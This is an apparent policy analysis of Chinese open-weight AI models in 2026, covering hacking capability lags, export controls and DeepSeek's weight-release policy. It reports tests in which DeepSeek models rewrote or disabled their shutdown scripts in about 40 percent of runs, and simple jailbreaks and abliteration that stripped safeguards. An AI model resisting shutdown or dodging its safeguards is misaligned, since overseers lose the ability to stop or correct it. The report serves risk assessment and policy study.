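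It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag, in *Open-weight models*, rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka's figures go up and down, and include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The evidence supports planning for a lag of several months in hacking, but not extrapolating a trend.

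Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). GLM-5.3, released three months later, roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench about four months after Anthropic had announced that model, so the gap on that test was shorter than even the low end of his range.

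### Biological risk and refusals

AISI and CAISI tested K3 only for hacking, so their assessment doesn't show whether K3 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has some evidence about biology, but it concerns whether the model will answer questions rather than its knowledge of the subject.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure even if it were useless to someone trying to make a weapon. The report includes no tests related to chemical weapons.

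The non-profit SaferAI found weaker safeguards in GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The biology tasks were dual-use, meaning that researchers also need help with them for legitimate purposes, so a model that helps with all of them doesn't necessarily have poor safeguards.

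The wording of a request made a large difference to whether GLM-5.2 refused it in CAISI's hacking tests. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve writing working exploits without any stated plan to harm someone. A criminal can leave out the purpose. Publicly available jailbreaks helped little and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which suggests that plain requests are the easier way to misuse it.

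Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They also tried abliteration, which alters a model's weights to suppress refusals, and found that GLM-5.3 then refused less but could still do most of its normal work. CAISI did not test altered models and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. For an open-weight model, a test of refusals mostly shows what a casual user will encounter. A test of biological knowledge would have been more useful because what the model knows matters more.

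### Testing without the power to delay

CAISI now publishes its model tests much sooner after release. Its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, came out after 36 days, and its test of GLM-5.2 after 22. The joint assessment of K3 came out seven days after launch, before anyone could download the weights. Publishing that quickly meant running a narrower set of tests.

Neither institute could make Moonshot wait, and the company published the weights as planned. A worse result might have persuaded it to hold them back, but four days would have been very little time to negotiate. Companies that host K3 still learned from the tests that they would need their own filters to block hacking requests. Officials learned that K3 was well short of the best American models, which weakened the case for emergency measures against it.

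Security teams can also use the results. Most have more flaws than they have time to fix, and they set priorities partly by how severe each flaw is and whether attackers are already using it. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests also considering whether open-weight models have managed to exploit it. If a new model exploits a flaw that older models couldn't, a company should check whether it runs the affected software and has installed the patch. The institute hasn't yet tested whether this improves decisions, and it warns companies not to postpone a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

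Tests of closed models give defenders far more notice, because they can prepare during the whole lag before an open-weight equivalent appears. Mythos Preview gave them about four months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Fasano and colleagues say that participants in Anthropic's restricted programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Since the lag can be only a few months, governments would do better to prepare when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability than to wait until an open-weight model is tested.

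Finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches users in time. Publishing a fix can help attackers in the days before users receive it. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

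Developers can also delay a release themselves. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's later results suggest that the extra work achieved little. The delay would have helped defenders more if an outside body had tested the model during those two weeks and published what it could do.

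Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed something close to this. Developers would give a US-backed standards body access to new models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later perhaps by law. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, sees the proposal as part of an emerging consensus in the American industry. But he points out that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies that keep control of their models, and K3 doesn't fit that assumption. An American standards body could invite Moonshot to take part but could do little to make it wait, though China's government could order a delay.

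## China's October 2026 draft export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the largest models. The public could comment until 15 November, but one part took effect immediately. Companies had to register exports of these technologies with MOFCOM in advance, which gave the government a way to learn about model releases before they happened.

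### How the export catalogue works

Chinese companies can export most technology freely. The exceptions are listed in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. It originally covered ordinary industrial technology, but a 2020 revision added many technologies with security uses, according to *中国における「輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト」の施行について* (2023) by CISTEC, a Japanese centre on export controls. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), and so gained a say in any sale.

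The catalogue, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has two parts. Nobody may export technologies in the first part, and companies need a licence to export those in the second. For all other technologies, companies only have to register the contract, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N) explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies to China's export controls, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. Six of the banned technologies and 17 of those needing a licence concern AI. The rest concern medicine and solar panels.

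### What the AI entries cover

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sorts the AI entries into technologies banned from export and technologies that need an export licence. Many of the entries apply only above a set level of performance.

| Subject | Banned | Needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | The same for "important data" |
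| Hacking | Malicious code generation that could threaten critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI tools for finding software flaws |
| Agents | High-performance agents used in those same systems | Methods for planning, using tools and working with other agents |
| Faked media | Certain systems for verifying that content is authentic | Very accurate detectors, and methods of hiding data in images and video |
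| Large models | – | Weights, code and design of models above any of three thresholds |
| Hardware | – | Design of AI and memory chips, and methods for running clusters of over 10,000 chips |
| Language | – | Voice identification, and translation of Chinese and minority languages |

"Core data" and "important data" are the two most protected classes in Chinese data law. A model trained on such data could need a licence, or be impossible to export, even if the data never left China. JT&N describes an exception for models in which important data makes up at most 0.1 percent of the training data, if the developer meets several safety conditions. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that would allow up to 30 billion tokens of important data. Outsiders would struggle to check the percentage, because most Chinese developers don't publish their training data.

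The entry on large models, which matters most for open weights, covers a model's weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture, along with methods for training it efficiently and running it quickly. A company that publishes only its weights would still need a licence to send its training code to a foreign partner.

### Three thresholds for large models

A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three conditions:

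- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It has reached a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The first threshold is the same as in South Korea's AI Basic Act and several American rules. Developers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

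Processing each token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Take a mixture-of-experts model with 3 trillion parameters in total, 100 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the first threshold, although the model has 50% more parameters than the second threshold requires. If all 3 trillion parameters were active, training would take 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than five times the first threshold.

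The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the compute used to train real Chinese models. Not all of their developers have published how much training text they used, so the table assumes 30 trillion tokens for each. This is plausible, since People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives 36 trillion for the pre-training behind a Qwen-based version of Singapore's Sea-Lion.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Compute at 30 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
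|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 160 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 175 trillion |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | 285 billion | 17 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 980 trillion |

According to ChinaTalk (2026), Epoch AI similarly estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

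The first threshold therefore covers no known Chinese model today, but Chinese developers may soon reach it. Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* reports that the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. If each chip had half the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 and ran at 40 percent of its own rated speed, the cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

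### How developers could argue or avoid them

Training compute is hard for officials to verify because they depend on the developer's records. Developers could also disagree about what to count, since failed runs, experiments and generating synthetic training data can all take a lot of computing power without being part of the final training run. If a model was made by further training an existing one, they could disagree about whether to include the compute that went into the base model.

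Parameters are much easier to count, since anyone with the weights can do it. This threshold also covers large mixture-of-experts models that the first one does not. ChinaTalk lists only four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8.

But a developer chooses how many parameters a model has, and could stop at 1.9 trillion. The number is also a poor guide to ability. None of Zhipu's models exceeds two trillion parameters, yet its GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than Kimi K3.

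Only the third threshold is likely to cover GLM-5.3. Shen (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had ranked among the global top three on leading benchmarks. A threshold based on ranking also adjusts automatically as the field advances, whereas the government would have to keep raising a fixed number.

The draft does not specify which ranking to use. It refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, but names none. A model could place in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree and that a place on a single narrow list might be enough. A cheap, mediocre model could qualify because it is popular, and a developer could bring its model under the controls by making it safer.

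Timing creates a further gap, because the ranking applies at the moment of export. A model can't be publicly ranked until people outside the company have used it. Testers had time to rank Kimi K3 because Moonshot offered it as a service before publishing the weights. A company that launched a model and published its weights on the same day could argue that the third threshold did not apply.

### Online access, private copies and open release

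On the day of the announcement, MOFCOM published answers to questions about the draft, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). According to MOFCOM, the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The same large model could therefore face different rules depending on how a company supplies it.

| How a company supplies a restricted model abroad | Proposed treatment |
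|---|---|
| Through an online service, website or app | No export licence |
| As a lightweight version on a user's device | No export licence |
| On its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| As a private copy for a foreign customer to run | Ordinary licence |
| By publishing the weights | Automatic licence available |
| Weights already public | Exempt |

MOFCOM says exports with an automatic licence could "basically" go ahead as soon as the company reports them. Akin notes the ministry hasn't released all the details. It is also unclear how much a company could shrink a model before it counted as a lightweight version.

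The exemption for public technology applies to every AI entry, including the banned ones. Automatic licences cover only technologies in the licensed part of the catalogue, so a developer couldn't use one to publish a model trained on core data. The government might punish a developer that published such a model anyway, but the weights would then be public, so later transfers would seem to be exempt.

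This distinction could determine how China treats models that are good at hacking. The draft bans technology for generating malicious code that meets certain technical standards and could attack critical systems. A general model that can write exploits might fall under this ban, in which case its developer could not publish it with an automatic licence. If the ban covers only specialised tools, the model could still qualify for open release. The risk of a ban gives developers a reason to reduce a model's hacking abilities before publishing it.

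The rules for private copies could affect foreign hosts. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. For instance, Moonshot might need an ordinary licence to give Microsoft a new Kimi model before its public release. Moonshot could avoid this by publishing the weights first, but it would still need permission to share any restricted code it had kept private.

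The draft therefore makes it easier for a Chinese company to release its best model publicly than to sell a copy to one foreign customer.

### The registration duty and its first users

MOFCOM started collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. The duty also covers exports that companies had started but not finished.

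Companies decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that companies must give details of the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. These requirements suit a private sale better than an open release, which has millions of possible recipients and no price. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release.

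ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the ministry introduced a registration duty alongside a draft. It suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Registration gives officials a chance to object before the weights are public, although it is not a licence.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian, which is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open release and overseas use. Some English-language headlines described this as approval, including Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*.

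Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that the post did not identify the models, destination countries or documents involved. MiniMax did tell Reuters that its registration covered some recently released and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. A company can therefore register a model before launching it.

These two cases are good evidence that the government wanted open releases to continue, since a state-linked account was advertising them. They are weaker evidence of how the procedure would work for a model that worried officials.

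### Earlier Chinese proposals for tiered rules

Chinese scholars had been discussing tighter controls for some time. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open models. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control at the roundtable. Developers of basic models would only have to file information with the government. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

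Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a list of models that developers must not publish. It would include models whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems.

By late July, Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience. Earlier in the year, MOFCOM met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on advanced models. At that meeting, officials also raised the possibility of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

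The companies seem to have influenced the October draft. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* cites two Beijing lawyers who compared it with a version from a few months earlier. They found that the ministry had adjusted several AI entries to keep up with the industry and had responded to companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian, which made their account public, had an interest in making the process look cooperative.

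Like Chen's plan, Announcement 48 has three levels of control, but it is much less strict on frontier models. Chen wanted a security assessment before a frontier model is released, whereas MOFCOM offers an automatic licence. None of the AI entries that Akin lists concerns biological or chemical weapons, so the draft leaves out much of what worried Huang. It does ban exports of certain methods for making pathogens more dangerous, but it classes them as biomedical technology.

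### Why Beijing proposed the controls

Thorbecke's column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* concludes that Beijing is only showing that it could cut off the supply of its best models, though some observers feared it was about to stop giving them away. The draft supports her view, because a government that wanted to end open releases would be unlikely to promise them automatic licences. Investors also appeared relieved when DeepSeek and MiniMax registered. MiniMax's shares rose nearly 17 percent the next day, according to World Journal.

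Another interpretation is that China wants leverage. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies the rest of the world depends on, such as methods for processing rare earths and making battery materials. Adding AI models would give Beijing something else to withhold in a dispute. MOFCOM has also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of WAICO, China's new international AI organisation, so it could use the rules to reward friendly countries.

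Open weights give China less leverage than rare earths do, because a downloaded copy of Qwen keeps working, whereas a factory that makes electric motors needs new magnets every month. Beijing could withhold only the next model, and it didn't need a new catalogue to do so. *AI出海与出口管制* explains that under the Foreign Trade Law, MOFCOM can temporarily restrict a technology that isn't in the catalogue if the State Council agrees. The new procedure adds earlier warning of a release.

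MOFCOM itself emphasises safety. It warns that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code to attack critical systems, and says that people must keep control of AI. This explanation fits the entries on hacking well, but not the treatment of large models. Open release gets an automatic licence, even though a criminal can most easily obtain a model whose weights are public. A sale to one identifiable customer poses less risk of misuse but needs an ordinary licence.

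Officials must also have known how capable open models had become. In July, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that China might find models too dangerous to release openly as they approached the abilities of Claude Mythos. By September, US government testers had found that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but MOFCOM still proposed automatic licences a month later.

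Intellectual property protection explains the draft better. The draft covers the training code that most open-weight developers keep private, and it treats large models most strictly when a company sells or licenses something it has not published. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also say the purpose is to prevent core technology from leaving the country. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that intellectual property protection affects national security.

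The registration duty for foreign takeovers supports this interpretation. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing forced the companies to reverse the deal after a security review. Under the draft rules, a similar takeover of a start-up with restricted technology would need an export licence, even if the start-up had moved its headquarters abroad.

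The rules for large models are therefore probably meant mainly to protect intellectual property, while the separate rules on hacking are meant for safety. If officials later decided that an open model was too dangerous, they could use the same procedure to review each release instead of issuing licences automatically. The United States has no equivalent procedure, because its export law largely exempts published weights.

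### After the comment period

The comment period ended on 15 November, and MOFCOM had published no final catalogue by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still refers to a proposed amendment. Law firms sometimes republish older articles, so these dates are not conclusive evidence that the amendment was still pending.

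Open releases continued in the meantime. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world. The model must therefore exceed the threshold of two trillion parameters. The newspaper celebrated the release and described open models as a way for developing countries to get advanced AI cheaply.

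ChinaTalk had predicted that the draft would encourage companies to publish large models quickly, because anything already public would be exempt from the final rules. Moonshot's release fits that prediction, but the company had been publishing models every few months anyway.

The ministry may still soften the draft. MOFCOM's *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022) proposed seven new entries in an earlier revision, but the final version added only four. The ministry also narrowed some of the new entries after hearing from industry, according to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024). Companies now have good reason to ask which rankings count towards the top ten and how small a lightweight version must be.

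That earlier revision took almost eleven months to go from the close of comments in January 2023 to the final catalogue in December. At the same pace, the AI rules would become final in October 2027, and the temporary registration duty would last a year.

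## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on releasing weights

DeepSeek set its own conditions for publishing models while the Chinese government's export rules were still unsettled. On 3 December 2026 the company released a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, its term for widespread harm from very capable AI. DeepSeek will keep publishing weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, but it may withhold those of its strongest models. According to the ChinaTechNews article *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), this is China's first policy on frontier risks written specifically for open weights.

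DeepSeek had made general promises before. In December 2024 it joined 16 other Chinese companies in committing to test for severe threats and to be open about what their models can do (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). A person familiar with the matter later said that the company ran internal tests for such risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’*. But the documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, mentioned no safety tests, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether there had been any.

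This silence was normal in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for about 31 (3.6 percent) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

### Separate approval for hosting and for weights

DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API (the connection that other programs use) and whether to publish the model's weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the first doesn't count towards the second, because a download doesn't include the filters on DeepSeek's servers.

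The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the measures against misuse work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that does deceive them.

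In each risk area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API. The comparison gives the model one of three levels:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
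| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin and the committee approves |

A red line marks a risk that the company would not accept. The analysis estimates how much risk remains after DeepSeek has applied its safety measures, and how far that remaining risk is from the red line. Models at L2 and L3 need this analysis for hosted use too.

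Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas without its outer filters. At L2 it must also consider a staged release, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. The release could start with hosted access or a few trusted testers, and DeepSeek could stop at any stage before the weights become public.

The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, but doesn't have to. DeepSeek keeps the teams that test models separate from those that release them. Each release will include a public statement of the risks evaluated and the reasons for publishing.

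### An imagined model

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and its testers score it from 0 to 100 in each area. The scores are invented to show the procedure, since the policy sets no fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 50 | L1 |
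| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 62 | L3 |

DeepSeek judges each area separately, so the model needs one red-line analysis for cyberattacks and another for loss of control, even though its average is well below that of the leading closed models.

DeepSeek first considers hosted access, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse and switch the model off. It might therefore reasonably approve the model for its website.

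DeepSeek then tests the model without the filters. If the model now writes working exploits that the filters used to block, DeepSeek might train it to refuse more of these requests, and the committee might then decide that the remaining cyber risk is acceptable. But if the analysis can't show a safety margin for loss of control, DeepSeek has to keep the weights private, however safe the model is in the other three areas.

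The company could then postpone the release, publish a different version or try to remove the dangerous ability. Customers could keep using the hosted model in the meantime.

### A baseline that rises with every release

The comparison with open-weight models tests marginal risk, so that a model is not withheld from honest users when criminals can already download a stronger one.

But the baseline rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model. A model that scores 45 percent on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, would have been at L2 for cyberattacks in early August 2026, because the best open-weight result then known from the government tests was Kimi K3's 32 percent. A month later it would have been at L1, because Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, which scored about 61 percent. The model would no longer have needed a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, though it would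 have been just as dangerous.

If GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to release, the policy would let DeepSeek release a second model that was nearly as dangerous. The second model could still do harm if it ran on cheaper hardware or was better at something the tests didn't measure.

DeepSeek's red lines refer to categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which the safety consultancy Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Under the framework's original method, evaluators consider where a model will run, who might misuse it and which of its abilities would help those people. A model in the "red zone" should not be developed or deployed further until its developer has reduced the risk, regardless of what other companies have released. DeepSeek applies its red lines only from L2 upwards.

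The upper limit also moves. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by several months, so DeepSeek may rarely have a model at L3. If closed models became dangerous enough to help with a major attack, an open model slightly behind them could be very dangerous and still be only at L2. DeepSeek would then depend on its red-line analysis to stop the release.

The level a model is assigned can also depend on who chooses the tests. When CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4, it compared the model with American ones on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported and, separately, on benchmarks it had left out. A developer that chooses easy or unsuitable tests could put a model at the wrong level without meaning to. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first badly underrated GLM-5.3 because of its test settings.

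### Judgement in place of fixed limits

DeepSeek's red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on international discussions that are still developing, according to Actualno. This approach is partly sensible, because fixed limits become outdated quickly and can fail to cover capable models, as the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in South Korean law shows. Judgement also lets DeepSeek weigh risks against benefits, such as letting security teams run a model on their own machines.

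Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek has followed its own policy. At L3 the company must keep traceable written records, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, but it hasn't promised to publish the full analysis. A reader of the public statement would learn that DeepSeek had found a safety margin, but not necessarily how large it was or which tests supported it.

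The committee's members may all be DeepSeek employees, some of them from teams that benefit when a model becomes popular. Separating testers from the release team helps, but the testers still work for the same company. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety and commercial interests conflict. DeepSeek can also rewrite the policy, which it plans to review at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

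Even so, the policy is a clear improvement on what DeepSeek did a year earlier. It deals with each kind of danger separately, which makes more sense than relying on overall rankings and parameter counts, as China's draft export controls do. Testing the model without outer filters also reflects what an attacker will have much more closely than testing the hosted service does.

A stricter version of that test would also use a maliciously retrained copy of the model, as OpenAI did before its open-weight releases in 2025. DeepSeek should do the same, particularly if it cites a model's harmless tendencies as one reason to release it. Further training can make a model start deceiving if it already has the ability.

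### Concordia AI's shutdown test

About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are already public, had tried to avoid being switched off. The Israeli news site ynet reports that DeepSeek commissioned the work. Concordia tracks dangerous abilities in models from 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

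Concordia's test gave V4 Pro a chance to interfere with the script that would shut it down. The model tried to rewrite the script in 40 percent of runs without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*.

The filters therefore prevented about 70 percent of the attempts. Someone who downloads V4 Pro gets the model without them, so the relevant figure for open weights is 40 percent. That figure also supports DeepSeek's decision to approve the two channels separately.

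It doesn't show that V4 Pro could escape human control in practice. Concordia found that the model had only limited ability to deceive people or copy itself. An attempt to rewrite a script in a test may not succeed, and even a successful one may not matter if the operator can cut the power.

A separate test by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, offers a possible explanation for such behaviour. The group tested a smaller model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, through DeepSeek's public API. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. The researchers thought the model's drive to finish its work sometimes outweighed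 caution. They also warned that it often seemed to recognise the test, so it might behave differently in normal use.

The similarity between 39 and 40 percent is probably a coincidence, since the models and test conditions differed. Fangcun's result does suggest a simple precaution, though. A company running downloaded weights can't use DeepSeek's filters, but it can instruct the model to accept shutdown. Most operators have good reason to do this because they want to be able to stop their own software, whereas a criminal has no reason to add instructions against hacking.

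DeepSeek's levels depend on ability, so they may miss this kind of problem. A fairly weak model that often resisted shutdown could be at L1, where only the ordinary safety assessment could prevent its release.

### Other Chinese developers in autumn 2026

Other Chinese companies also became more cautious. In November Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson. Both companies' recent models are also better at defensive work. Zhipu had warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

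Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm. The government had also given companies a strong reason to act. Its October draft export controls would ban exporting certain tools for attacking critical systems, and in early November China's economic planning agency promised faster work on safety standards. Either safety concerns or fear of regulation would have led Tencent and Moonshot to weaken the same abilities, so their decisions don't show which mattered more.

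Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship, three months after publishing those of Qwen3.8-Max. Withholding weights does more to prevent misuse than any change to a published model, because Alibaba controls access. But Alibaba had previously kept its flagships closed for years to earn money from them, so the decision is weak evidence of a new concern for safety. It still publishes smaller models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) links to 4 December news of one, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

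### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Any protection for a downloaded model has to be built into its weights, and how long it lasts depends on the method the developer used.

Trained refusals are the easiest protection to undo. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, calls the safeguards in DeepSeek V4 Pro brittle and points out that once someone shares a way to bypass them, that method works on released copies indefinitely.

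A developer can also use a technique called unlearning, which trains a finished model to perform worse on a dangerous subject. The aim is to remove the knowledge as well as to stop the model from sharing it. But some of the knowledge often remains in the weights, and retraining can bring it back.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer than defences added later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a tenfold advantage, but an attacker with enough data and computing power can still get past the filtering. If removing a model's safeguards cost ten times the few thousand dollars mentioned by the House committees' chairmen, it would cost tens of thousands, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded criminal group.

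A filtered model may still be able to apply a technique it never learned if a user gives it a document about the technique or connects it to a search engine.

Hacking is especially hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Repairing a flaw requires understanding it, and GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's published repairs into working attacks on Firefox. Removing explicit attack code from the training data would make such attacks harder to produce, but a strong programming model could reconstruct some of what was removed from ordinary software. Xiaojian Li, Fangcun's founder, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method eliminates the risk.

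Filtering is also hard to fit into DeepSeek's procedure, because the company determines a model's level only after training, when the model has already learned from the dangerous material. To remove an ability at that point, DeepSeek must either use a less durable method or retrain the model from an earlier stage, at great expense. To get the full benefit of filtering, it would have to choose what to leave out months before its testers or the ethics committee had a model to assess.

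## Attacks with downloaded models, and what can be monitored after release

Hackers were using DeepSeek's models well before the company set conditions for publishing them. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (29 October 2026) describes a spying campaign by a group that the American security company links to China. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, mainly with a DeepSeek model.

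DeepSeek publishes its weights, but nobody has shown that Vapor Panda downloaded them. If it used a hosted model instead, the host could have seen the attacks and cut them off.

### What CrowdStrike observed

Vapor Panda used ARTEX, a Chinese program for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). ARTEX has no model of its own. It connects to one, gives it tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

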